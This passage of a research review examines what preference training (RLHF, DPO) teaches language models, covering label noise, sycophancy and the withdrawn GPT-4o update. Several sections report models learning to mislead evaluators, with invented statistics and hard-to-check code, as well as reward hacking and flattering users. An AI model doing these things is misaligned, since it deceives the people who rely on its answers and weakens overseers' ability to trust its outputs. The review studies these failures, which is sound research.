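Better SFT examples can also replace much of what preference labels add. When Karouzos and colleagues included news summaries in the SFT data, Llama won 57.3% of comparisons on news without any preference training, nearly matching the models trained on Reddit preferences. The labels may therefore have helped mostly by making up for missing examples.

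The loss of variety also reappeared. The researchers sampled 16 summaries of each article and measured how much they differed in meaning, on a scale where zero means that all 16 are equivalent. SFT on Reddit data scored 0.46 and DPO scored 0.24. This drop is expected because the training objective concentrates probability on the highest-scoring answers. Less variety may be harmless in a news summary but a loss in fiction or brainstorming. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* found that SFT also affects diversity, though not the same kinds as reward-based training.

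Diversity fell most when models were trained to imitate another model. Karouzos and colleagues built artificial preference pairs in which a larger model's summary was always labeled as better than the original. After training on these pairs with DPO or similar methods, diversity fell to 0.07 or 0.08. About 10% of the summaries began with the stock phrase "The article discusses", close to the larger model's own rate, compared with about 0.2% of summaries from models trained on the Reddit data. Win rates still rose, because the judge was shown one summary at a time and could not detect the repetition.

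### Whether the comparisons are fair

Most comparisons give preference training an advantage, because the RLHF model usually receives extra data and computation on top of the same SFT stage. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, that the field still lacks a systematic comparison of the two stages.

The survey also explains how closely the methods are related. SFT is equivalent to reinforcement learning with an unusual reward:

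reward(y) = 1 / π(y | x) if y is the example answer, and 0 otherwise

Supervised fine-tuning can be described as reinforcement learning in which only the example answer gets a reward, equal to one divided by the model's probability of writing it. An example that the model would write 1% of the time gets a reward of 100, while one that it would write half the time gets 2. Every other answer gets zero, whether it is nearly as good as the example or dangerously wrong. Preference training adds information about those other answers, which can include the model's own attempts.

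The choice of training data can affect how well SFT transfers to other kinds of reasoning. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems whose answers a program could check, then tested it on other kinds of reasoning. With one correct solution per problem, SFT transferred less well than reinforcement learning, which had used eight attempts per problem. With the same number of correct solutions as reinforcement learning, about 39,000, SFT transferred nearly as well. When the incorrect attempts were added, bringing the total to about 138,000, it did as well or better.

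"Equal data" can therefore mean the same number of problems, correct solutions or attempts, and which method does better depends on which of these the researchers choose. With human preferences, they can also choose to match the budget. Writing a good answer usually takes longer than choosing between two, so an equal budget would buy more preference labels than demonstrations.

Training prompts that vary too little can also make SFT look worse than it is. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, trained models to solve a box-pushing puzzle with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right". When the instructions changed the commands to numbers, the models failed. But when the researchers kept the new instructions and scored the answers by the old commands, the models did about as well as before. The models had learned to solve the puzzle and to ignore the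 part of the prompt that never varied in training. Using random command words in training largely fixed the problem.

Neither paper shows that SFT makes reinforcement learning unnecessary. Hou and colleagues took many of their SFT solutions from a model already trained with reinforcement learning, and Lin and colleagues did the same for their examples of worked reasoning. SFT was therefore copying good solutions that reinforcement learning had already found. Both papers also used tasks with checkable answers, so their results may not apply to human preferences.

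The artificial preference pairs that Karouzos and colleagues built come closer to a fair test, because SFT and the other methods all learned from the same winning summaries. On news articles, SFT won 83.4% of comparisons, against 78.5% for DPO and 80.2% for GRPO, so preference training added nothing here. But the larger model's summary won every pair, so the labels contained no judgement about which of its summaries were good, which human labels could supply.

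### "Cannot" and "do not"

Preference training can teach a model values, if "values" means the positions it takes. When DPO was run on identical prompts and answers but with the labels reversed, it produced models with opposite stances. This is compatible with the selection account, because arguments on both sides of abortion are common in pretraining data, so the model needed the labels only to learn which side to take.

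The evidence partly supports the claim that the usual data do not teach values. The claim holds well for DPO and UltraFeedback on moral and political questions, but less well for SimPO, which moved support for climate action by 27 points. It doesn't hold for every value, as the Arena votes on refusals showed. A label can carry information about a value only if the two answers in the pair differ on it, as many of the Arena pairs did.

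The labels must also favour one side. In Bhatia and colleagues' dataset, every label on a topic favoured the same side, whereas human annotators would disagree about abortion. Their disagreement would weaken the signal but might not prevent a large change. At the β of 0.1 that Bhatia and colleagues used for DPO, a 55% majority of annotators would turn a model's even split between support and opposition into 88% support. A developer who adds pairs with a wide value gap could therefore give a narrow majority's view to nearly every user.

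It is risky to infer annotators' values from the stances of a model trained on the usual data. The WildChat models were neutral about abortion before preference training, largely because they had been trained on conversations in which GPT-3.5 declined to take sides.

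## Whether models learn to be right or to be approved of

Testing whether RLHF teaches models to be right or only to seem right requires tasks with known answers, which political questions lack. Wen and colleagues used reading-comprehension questions and programming problems, and found that RLHF raised human approval by 6 to 14 points while correctness hardly changed. This is the most direct evidence that RLHF teaches models to win approval rather than to be right. The result probably overstates the effect of ordinary training, because in the reading task the reward models never saw the passages the questions were about.

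### Higher approval without more correct answers

Each reading question came with a passage of about 5,000 tokens and two possible answers. The model had to pick an answer and argue for it. Wen and colleagues first trained Llama-2-7B to imitate example arguments, then applied PPO with either a task-specific reward model trained on people's judgements of such arguments or a general one trained on Arena votes. For the programming task, Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote Python programs for problems from the APPS benchmark, which averages 34 tests per problem.

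Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they simulated one. Evaluators in a pilot wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests in the benchmark. This rule matched human verdicts almost as well as the evaluators matched one another (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63, respectively).

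The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and ten computing and engineering students to judge outputs from before and after RLHF, on 250 questions per task. Readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage, while students had ten minutes and could run each program on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments, and neither knew which model had written an output.

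| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, simulated reward | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

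Correctness barely changed in either case. In programming, wrong verdicts rose by as much as approval did, so nearly all the additional approvals went to wrong programs. With the task-specific reward, wrong verdicts rose by more than approval, so readers must also have rejected more correct answers than before. They were then wrong about 58.5% of the outputs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between two choices.

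Before RLHF, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards they were more consistent, and some included invented statistics that readers found convincing. Programs written after RLHF were also harder to read. On one problem, the program written before RLHF passed 58.1% of the benchmark's tests, but its clear structure let an evaluator spot a missing condition. The program written after RLHF passed 32.6% of the benchmark's tests, but it passed all three tests the evaluator wrote.

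Carelessness among the evaluators probably doesn't explain the result. Readers used their full three minutes both before and after RLHF, and students spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the reward, so the result was not due to a few gullible people.

The time limit probably mattered. A passage of 5,000 tokens takes about 15 minutes to read, so readers with three minutes had to rely heavily on the model's argument. Wen and colleagues point out that public feedback often comes from untrained users who may spend only a minute on an answer. But the answer key came from people who had no time limit, so evaluators with more time would presumably have caught many of the errors.

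A classifier that reads a model's internal activity did not reliably detect the errors either. It did little better than guessing on programs written after RLHF, although it had almost perfectly identified the flawed programs of a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them.

### The same training with a correct reward

Wen and colleagues also repeated the training, this time rewarding the reading model only for choosing the correct answer and the programming model only for passing every test. They had people evaluate the results on 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, while approval rose slightly or fell. Evaluators accepted wrong answers much less often than after training on the flawed rewards.

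This control used the same starting models and algorithm, so the misleading answers depended on what the reward favoured and were not a general side effect of PPO or further training. Models with 7 billion parameters could also improve at these tasks, so their small size does not explain why correctness stayed flat under the flawed rewards. A developer who compared the two kinds of training by human approval alone would have chosen the one that produced fewer correct answers.

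However, the control changed more than the reward's accuracy. In the reading task, the new reward ignored the model's argument. Readers often found its explanations unconvincing and answered "unsure", which counted as not approving. Approval may have stayed flat because the model was not trained to explain its answers. Rewarding convincing arguments only when the answer was correct would have tested this.

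The programming result is cleaner, because a program comes with no separate argument. Evaluators became more confident in their verdicts, and their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. But neither control learned its reward from preference labels. The reading reward came from the answer key, which people had settled without a time limit, and the programming reward came from the benchmark's tests. The experiment therefore cannot show whether a reward model trained on comparisons by more careful annotators would have been as good as these rewards.

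### A failed replication

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the original study's code. During training, the code cut each passage to 482 tokens before giving it to the model. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage. They therefore had no way to check an answer, and the policy could raise its reward mainly by arguing more persuasively. When they reran the original code, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the trained model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

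They then repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both models the full passage, switched to Llama 3.1 8B, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it stayed near 50% in the original experiment.

When they withheld the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. They still report that "reward hacking" disappeared, meaning that the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. This definition leaves out the main finding they were testing, that approval rose while correctness stayed flat. They ran no human evaluation, so it is unknown whether people would have found the new model's wrong answers more convincing.

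The original researchers told Chandna and colleagues that they had limited the information on purpose, because evaluators with little time cannot check a long passage either. Some annotation is done under those conditions, but the paper presented its method as standard RLHF, and a developer would normally give a reward model the text that a question is about. The reading result is therefore good evidence of what a model learns when its reward cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but we can infer little from it about how often ordinary RLHF produces such a reward.

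The correctness control complicates the criticism a little. If it used the same shortened passages, then those passages, or the questions themselves, still contained enough information for the policy to improve once the reward depended on being right. The reward model's missing information would then be a bigger problem than the policy's.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the programming experiment, but they note that its code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. The simulated reward also limits the conclusion because it fully rewarded any program that handled the two easiest cases. The experiment therefore tested a weak automatic check that resembles hurried evaluators, and it used no preference labels.

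### How a slight bias becomes a strong habit

Most annotators can check more than those reward models could, so their labels will usually be less biased. Training can still turn a small bias into a frequent behaviour, because the optimal policy reweights each answer by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the KL penalty.

Let g be 1 for answers with some trait, such as agreeing with the user, and 0 for all others. Write E₀ for an average over the answers that the SFT model would give to a prompt. After training, the share of answers with the trait is

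E₀[g · exp(r/β)] / E₀[exp(r/β)]

Shapira and colleagues subtract the original share, E₀[g], and obtain an exact formula for the change:

change = Cov₀(g, exp(r/β)) / E₀[exp(r/β)]

The trait becomes more common if it goes together with a high value of exp(r/β) among the starting model's answers. When rewards are small compared with β, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and the formula simplifies to

change ≈ Cov₀(g, r) / β = p(1 − p) · Δ / β

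where p is the original share and Δ is the difference in average reward between answers with the trait and answers without it.

In the earlier example, a 55% preference corresponded to a reward gap of 0.2. If the favoured answers are those that agree with the user, and they make up 40% of the starting model's answers, the approximation with β at 1 predicts a rise of 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.2, or 4.8 points. That brings the share to about 45%, which matches the exact result. With β at 0.1, the approximation is less accurate because the reward gap is no longer small compared with β. It predicts that 88% of answers will agree with the user, while the exact formula gives 83%.

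A stronger KL penalty would keep the rise small, but it would weaken everything else that the labels teach as well.

The example assumes that every agreeing answer beats every correction by the same margin. Without that assumption, training may not increase agreement even if annotators prefer it in most comparisons. Suppose that 90% of the starting model's corrections are clumsy and 10% are excellent. Annotators prefer an agreeing answer to a clumsy correction 60% of the time, but to an excellent correction only 1% of the time. Overall, they choose agreement in 54% of comparisons. Yet with β at 1, training reduces agreement from 40% of answers to 6%, because excellent corrections score so high.

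Shapira and colleagues prove that what matters instead is the average log-odds of preferring an answer that agrees with the user's false belief over one that corrects it, taken across all such pairs. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the preferences, weak optimisation increases sycophancy when this average is above zero and reduces it when the average is below zero. In the example it is slightly below zero, because one strong preference for the correction outweighs nine slight preferences for agreement. If Bradley–Terry doesn't fit, the proof guarantees an increase only when the average is large enough to outweigh the reward model's errors on such pairs.

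Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreeing with a user's mistake. They took factual questions and added a wrong suggestion or an unfounded objection from the user. A language model then wrote 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each prompt, and the reward models scored them. Agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. This result was not guaranteed, because the researchers had sorted the prompts into these two groups using a different model's answers.

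They also found that a model trained with PPO agreed with users more often, averaged over all prompts, than the SFT model it started from. This is somewhat surprising, since the reward models favoured correction on most prompts. The gap in reward may have been larger on the prompts where agreement scored higher. Another possible explanation is the factor p(1 − p), which is close to zero when the starting model is already sure of its answer, so the reward has little effect on those prompts.

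In theory, subtracting a penalty from the reward of every answer that endorses a false belief can cancel the effect. In the 55% example, the right penalty is 0.2. But applying the penalty requires a reliable way to detect such answers during training, and Shapira and colleagues have not tested their version of it in practice.

It is less clear why annotators would favour agreement. They may find it more supportive, or they may share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers. Working conditions could produce another shared bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that prolonged stress changes what annotators prefer, but they have not yet tested the idea.

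### How far labels favour agreement

A 55% preference for agreement is realistic. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to compare the answers in 15,000 HH-RLHF pairs on 23 features, then predicted the human labels from those features. With the other features held constant, no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win.

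However, agreement is often appropriate. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to judge how strongly each answer validated a user's claim and whether the claim was valid. On 299 examples checked by people, the model's judgments about inappropriate agreement matched the human majority 92% of the time.

| Dataset | Preferred answer was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | More agreeable answer's share of wins when the two differed |
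|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

The values in the last column, calculated from the other columns, fall on either side of 55%, but they include agreement with users who were right. In HH-RLHF and Arena, the more agreeable answer led by about 14 points when the user had made a valid factual claim, which may simply mean that annotators preferred correct answers.

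A better test of sycophancy is how people label answers to users who are wrong. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the more agreeable answer led by 23.4 points in Arena and 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, and trailed by 2.3 points in Community Alignment. Arena votes therefore strongly favour flattery on this kind of claim, but labels do not favour it in general. Arena voters judge answers to their own questions, so the result fits the conjecture of Shapira and colleagues, although the datasets differ in many other ways.

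Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that a reward model trained on many valid claims could learn to reward agreement in general. This would be a shortcut of the kind that the surface-feature account describes, and it could arise even if annotators rewarded agreement only when it was deserved.

Sharma and colleagues also used 266 common misconceptions to test the preference model with which Anthropic had trained Claude 2. The model scored an answer that endorsed the misconception higher than a plain correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained the error, the model usually scored the correction higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also preferred these fuller corrections overall, though less reliably on harder misconceptions.

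The 95% is a worst case, because the researchers generated 4,096 sycophantic answers to each misconception and used another preference model to pick the best, while the human-written corrections included no explanation. The result shows that a polished falsehood can beat a bare correction, which may partly reflect a preference for detail.

Optimising against the Claude 2 preference model had mixed effects on sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues used it to select the best of up to 32 answers, the chosen answers deferred less often to a user's wrong suggestion and repeated fewer of the user's mistakes. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, however, the language model became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to tailor its feedback to what users said they liked. The preference model's training data combined human labels for helpfulness with AI labels for harmlessness,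 so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the human labels.

### Agreement without preference labels

Some sycophancy was already present when Claude 2's reinforcement learning began, so pretraining or SFT must have contributed. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of sycophancy in 13 versions of open models, from base models to public releases. They gave the models multiple-choice questions and either included a claim such as "I think the answer is B" in the prompt or objected after the model had answered.

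Every base model already gave weight to claims in the prompt, and more to a professor's than to an unreliable stranger's. Further training largely kept this ranking but made the models much more confident in their own answers, so the same claim changed fewer answers. This helps explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether base models are sycophantic, since a lower rate of changed answers may only mean that the model started out more certain.

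When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", however, the base models mostly kept their correct answers. The released models abandoned more than half of the correct answers they had been least sure of, and between 6% and 52% of those they had been surest of.

This behaviour appeared after SFT, before any preference training. DPO then reduced it in the Tülu 3 models, but in the OLMo 2 models it grew at every later stage. Preference training is therefore not necessary for this kind of sycophancy and does not always increase it. It could still be an indirect cause, since SFT data often include answers from models that were trained with RLHF. The results come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that answered with a single letter, so models that reason before answering may behave differently.

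Sycophancy can also increase without human labels. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B with rewards from an AI judge and varied only the judge's rubric. Inappropriate agreement was 2.95 points higher with rubrics that emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness than with rubrics that de-emphasised them. The researchers had chosen values likely to increase sycophancy, and emphasising randomly chosen values sometimes increased it and sometimes reduced it.

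### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

The best-known case of sycophancy in a public model is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI completed on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the update had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

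The longer account describes several changes released together, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the thumbs ratings probably amplified the shift. It calls this an early assessment and says only that each change "may have played a part".

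Before the release, the update had done well on automatic evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the positive signals from users.

The incident shows that a leading developer's usual checks could miss a marked rise in sycophancy, and that users' approval counted in favour of releasing the model. Wen and colleagues describe the same risk, but here it arose in a public product and without their artificial reward. The update as a whole very probably caused the rise, since OpenAI returned users to the earlier version and described that version's answers as more balanced.

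The incident does not show which change was responsible, because OpenAI released the changes together. OpenAI suspects that they mattered in combination. The incident is also not direct evidence about preference labels from paid annotators, because thumbs ratings come from users, who rate one answer at a time rather than comparing answers. OpenAI does not specify whether annotators' comparisons were part of the primary reward signal. If they were, they may even have helped to restrain sycophancy. To measure the effect of the thumbs ratings, OpenAI would have to train the same update without them, and it reports no such run in either statement.

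## Cleaning, filtering and replacing human labels

If preference training passes human judgement on to a model, better labels should produce a better model, and labels from another source should produce a different one. Researchers have removed or reversed suspect labels, given reliable annotators more weight, and used language models as annotators. All three methods have raised win rates in some experiments. But researchers usually relied on models both to choose which labels to change and to judge the results, so the gains are weaker evidence about human judgement than they seem.

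### Labels that reward models reject

In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (2024), Yeh, Tao and colleagues counted how many of eight public reward models agreed with each label in HH-RLHF. A model agreed with a label if it scored the annotator's chosen answer higher than the rejected one.

| Models that agreed with the label | Helpfulness pairs | Harmlessness pairs | All pairs |
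|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 8.0% | 7.1% |
| One to three | 14.2% | 30.9% | 18.7% |
| Four to seven | 36.6% | 38.7% | 37.2% |
| All eight | 42.4% | 22.3% | 37.1% |

For about 26% of the labels, most of the eight models in the committee disagreed with the annotator. In one pair, a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas. One reply recommended a bed and toys, and the other suggested asking the dog. The annotator preferred the second reply, but all eight models disagreed.

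Three people then relabelled 160 of the pairs, 40 from each row of the table. The more reward models had agreed with a label, the more often these people agreed with it too. Where all eight models and most of the people disagreed with the original label, the researchers attributed 64% of the disagreements to plain mistakes. The new annotators could also answer that both replies were bad, and often did for harmlessness pairs, whereas the original annotators had to pick one.

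Yeh and colleagues used these findings to clean the dataset. They reversed the labels that all eight models rejected and removed the harmlessness pairs on which only one to three models agreed. This changed about 15% of the data. They then trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on the cleaned and the original data, and GPT-4o compared the two models' answers to 100 prompts. The model trained on cleaned data won or tied 77% of the time. Because this figure counts ties as successes, it would be above 50% even if the two models were equally good.

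Accuracy at predicting labels rose from 72% to 83%, but each model was tested on a different set, and the second model's test set had also been cleaned. Removing disputed labels makes a test easier whether or not those labels were wrong.

### Disputed labels and wrong labels

When a reward model disagrees with a label, the model may be wrong. Suppose that 16% of labels are wrong and that a model independently misjudges 17% of pairs. The model and the labels will disagree on about 28% of pairs, and the label will be right in slightly more than half of these. Reversing every disputed label would therefore raise the share of wrong labels from 16% to 17%.

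A unanimous committee of reward models is more reliable than one model only if its members make different mistakes. Many public reward models were trained on the same data, such as the AI-rated UltraFeedback. If all eight models are biased towards long answers, they may all reject a label that correctly marks a short answer as better. They may also reject the sincere choice of an annotator with unusual preferences. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that their committee may not match people's true preferences. Their relabelled pairs provide some independent support, but only 40 of those pairs came from the group that all eight models rejected.

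Using reward models to check labels is more circular when the models were trained on those same labels. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF and averaged their scores. In about 25% of the training pairs, the response labeled as worse had the higher average score. They then sorted a validation set by how strongly the models supported each label, and asked GPT-4 to label the same pairs. GPT-4 agreed with 16% of the 500 least supported labels, 54% of the labels on pairs with nearly equal average scores, and 96% of the 500 most supported labels.

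A new reward model trained only on the least supported tenth of the data did worse than chance, and reversing those labels improved it. Those labels therefore contradict a pattern in the rest of the data, which GPT-4 also follows. The experiment can't show whether the pattern reflects quality or something simpler that people and GPT-4 both favour.

Model-based estimates of label noise can also differ widely between datasets. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, used Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that a trained classifier confidently contradicts. It flagged 39.0% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 47.8% in SHP, a dataset based on Reddit votes, but only 3.6% in HelpSteer.

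The tenfold difference between the estimates for HelpSteer and HH-RLHF is not a fair measure of how reliable their annotators were, because HelpSteer's annotators scored single answers, whereas HH-RLHF's compared two. The count for HH-RLHF is 321,600 items, exactly twice its 160,800 training pairs, so Cleanlab probably assessed each answer separately, with chosen answers labelled good and rejected ones bad. A bad answer would then be labelled good whenever an annotator correctly picked the less harmful of two harmful replies. If both answers in every pair were equally good, half of these labels would look wrong. HelpSteer's estimate may be too low, because Pan and colleagues reduced its five-point scores to two classes, which hides any mistake that stays within a class.

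The same paper proposes a training method that leaves out labels that conflict with those of similar texts. The method raised the safety scores of two policies by one to five percentage points on three benchmarks compared with ordinary reward-model training, as judged by DeepSeek-V3. Pan and colleagues warn that it may fail when label errors follow a consistent pattern, which is also when they do the most harm.

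### Removing labels or reversing them

In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 cleaning methods on four datasets. For each method, they trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on the cleaned data and used GPT-4o to compare it with the same model trained on the original data. For five of the methods, the table shows how often the model trained on cleaned data won or tied.

| Cleaning method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
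|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove labels that most of six reward models reject | 70.5% | 65.0% | 77.0% | 75.0% |
| Reverse those labels | 69.5% | 63.5% | 55.0% | 49.5% |
| Remove labels that GPT-4o rejects | 49.0% | 67.5% | 73.0% | 47.0% |
| Reverse those labels | 57.0% | 58.5% | 62.5% | 51.5% |
| Keep the 6,000 most complex prompts and ignore the labels | 76.0% | 63.5% | 78.0% | 55.0% |

Removing suspect labels usually worked better than reversing them. Removing a correct label only wastes it, but reversing it adds an error, so reversal helps only if more than half of the rejected labels are wrong. On HelpSteer2, removing the labels that the committee rejected produced a clear gain, but reversing them produced none, which suggests that many of them were right or that neither answer was better.

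Individual results are erratic, however. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a separate reward model gave the original model's answers an average score of 6.3. Removing the labels that most of the committee rejected raised the average to 8.5, but removing only those that all six rejected lowered it to 3.3. Unanimous rejection should identify bad labels more reliably, so chance variation between training runs may be large.

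The method in the last row is close to a control because it doesn't use the labels. It had the highest win-or-tie rate of the 13 methods on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, so a gain after cleaning need not come from correcting annotators' judgements. Yeh and Li also repeated supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers in each cleaned dataset, so every method changed both the comparisons and the examples the model imitated. Better examples could account for some of the improvement.

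### Weighting annotators by reliability

When several people label each pair, a developer can estimate who is reliable without knowing the correct labels. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) introduces Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), which builds on a statistical method from 1979. RGPO assumes that each pair has a hidden true preference, which can be A, B or a tie. It estimates how often each annotator gives each label for each true preference, uses those rates to infer the true preferences, and repeats the two steps until the estimates settle.

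Suppose two annotators who are right 60% of the time choose A, and one who is right 90% of the time chooses B. If A and B were equally likely beforehand and ties are ignored, the odds in favour of B are

(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.4 / 0.6)² = 4

so B is the better answer with a probability of 80%, although a majority vote would pick A.

RGPO then drops the pairs it classifies as tied and gives the remaining pairs more weight in training when reliable annotators agree on them. Huang and colleagues tested it on MultiPref, which has 227 annotators, and HelpSteer2. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained with DPO on MultiPref.

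| Training | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3% | 36.9% |
| DPO, all annotators count equally | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| DPO, labels with the lowest stated confidence removed | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| DPO with RGPO's training weights only | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| DPO with RGPO's inferred preferences only | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| DPO with both parts of RGPO | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Across two models, two datasets and three training algorithms, RGPO raised the length-corrected score in all 12 comparisons and the Arena-Hard score in ten. This is fairly consistent evidence that handling disagreement better improves the trained model. The largest gain was on HelpSteer2, where Llama trained with SimPO scored 6.1% on Arena-Hard without RGPO and 26.1% with it. Both scores are below the 36.9% the model had scored before any of this training.

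Most of the gain in the table came from the inferred preferences. The training weights vary only modestly, since the formula gives an evenly split pair at least half the weight of a unanimous one. The inferred preferences change the data much more. When every annotator's vote counted equally, 12% of MultiPref pairs were ties. Under RGPO, 29% were, so the model trained on about a fifth fewer pairs. Just removing the labels in which annotators expressed the least confidence achieved about half of RGPO's gain on Arena-Hard.

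Dropping contested pairs may therefore matter more than knowing which annotators are reliable. The HelpSteer2 results also suggest this. That dataset doesn't identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues used each label's position in the list as a stand-in for a person. They found systematic differences between positions and argue that these still carry useful information. But if each position mixes labels from several people, RGPO helped without measuring any individual annotator's reliability.

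The method also has the same weakness as reward-model committees. It estimates an annotator's reliability from agreement with the inferred consensus, so an annotator with a firm minority taste looks unreliable, just as a careless one does. The paper describes the hidden preference as a statistical summary rather than the one correct answer, but training on it still favours the consensus, which is a drawback if the labels are meant to show how users differ.

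### AI labels in place of human ones

In an early comparison of human and AI labels, Lee and colleagues (2023) found that AI feedback aligned models about as well as human feedback, according to *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026). The labels may still have contained different judgements, since two sets of labels that disagree about many pairs could both teach a model to write clear, complete answers.

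*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) combined human and AI labels. GPT-4o first labelled all the pairs, and a reward model was trained on its labels. The method automatically reversed the labels that the reward model most strongly contradicted and sent the next most doubtful pairs to human annotators. It then trained a new reward model, counting each human label several times. After several rounds, the final reward model relabelled the whole dataset.

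The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B with DPO on each set of labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then compared each trained model's responses with the SFT model's on about 4,000 test prompts per dataset.

| Source of the labels | Win rate on HH-RLHF | Win rate on Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| Original human labels | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o, with 6–7% "human" labels chosen at random | 52.5% | 59.8% |
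| "Human" labels for every pair | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| RLTHF, with 6–7% "human" labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that RLTHF beat full human annotation with 6–7% of the effort. However, they had altered the "human" labels by training a reward model on the annotators' original choices and reversing every label that conflicted with its scores, which was 25% in HH-RLHF and 20% in the summaries. They treated the resulting labels as correct throughout, and used them wherever the method called for human annotation instead of asking people.

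After this change, every "human" label agreed with a reward model. RLTHF therefore had to train one reward model to match another, which is easier than predicting people who contradict each other. With 6% of the labels, its reward model reached 89.6% accuracy on HH-RLHF, measured against the altered labels. The experiment shows that a few well-chosen labels can correct GPT-4o towards a consistent standard, but not that the same number of real annotations would be enough.

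The original human labels are more informative about what people contributed. On summaries, training on them worked no better than training on GPT-4o's labels, which fits Lee and colleagues' finding. On HH-RLHF, neither set of labels led to much improvement over supervised fine-tuning. Reversing a quarter of the human labels then raised the win rate from 51.0% to 55.7% without adding any new human judgement. The reward model had learned a pattern from all the labels, and the reversals made the exceptions fit it. This kind of gain is expected under the preference account, but it could also come from a surface feature that most annotators and Claude both favour.

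### AI judges told that they had chosen the other answer

When AI judges replace human annotators, their labels may still not reflect stable preferences. Wu gave fifteen language models a version of the swapped-choice test. Each model chose the answer it thought was better in each of 200 pairs from HH-RLHF and explained why. Wu then calmly told the model that it had preferred the other answer and asked what made that one stronger.

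Nine models accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time, while the other six accepted it 4.1% to 33.0% of the time. In another condition, the message described the model's choice correctly but argued that the other answer was much better and asked the model to reconsider. The thirteen models with valid results gave up their choice in a median of 91.4% of cases.

The low acceptance rates don't necessarily mean that most models had firm preferences, because the models could check their first reply, which was still in the conversation. Human participants had to rely on memory. When Wu had the models first reply with only a letter and no reasons, four of the fifteen accepted the false statement significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still noticed the false statement almost every time, perhaps because they reread the two answers.

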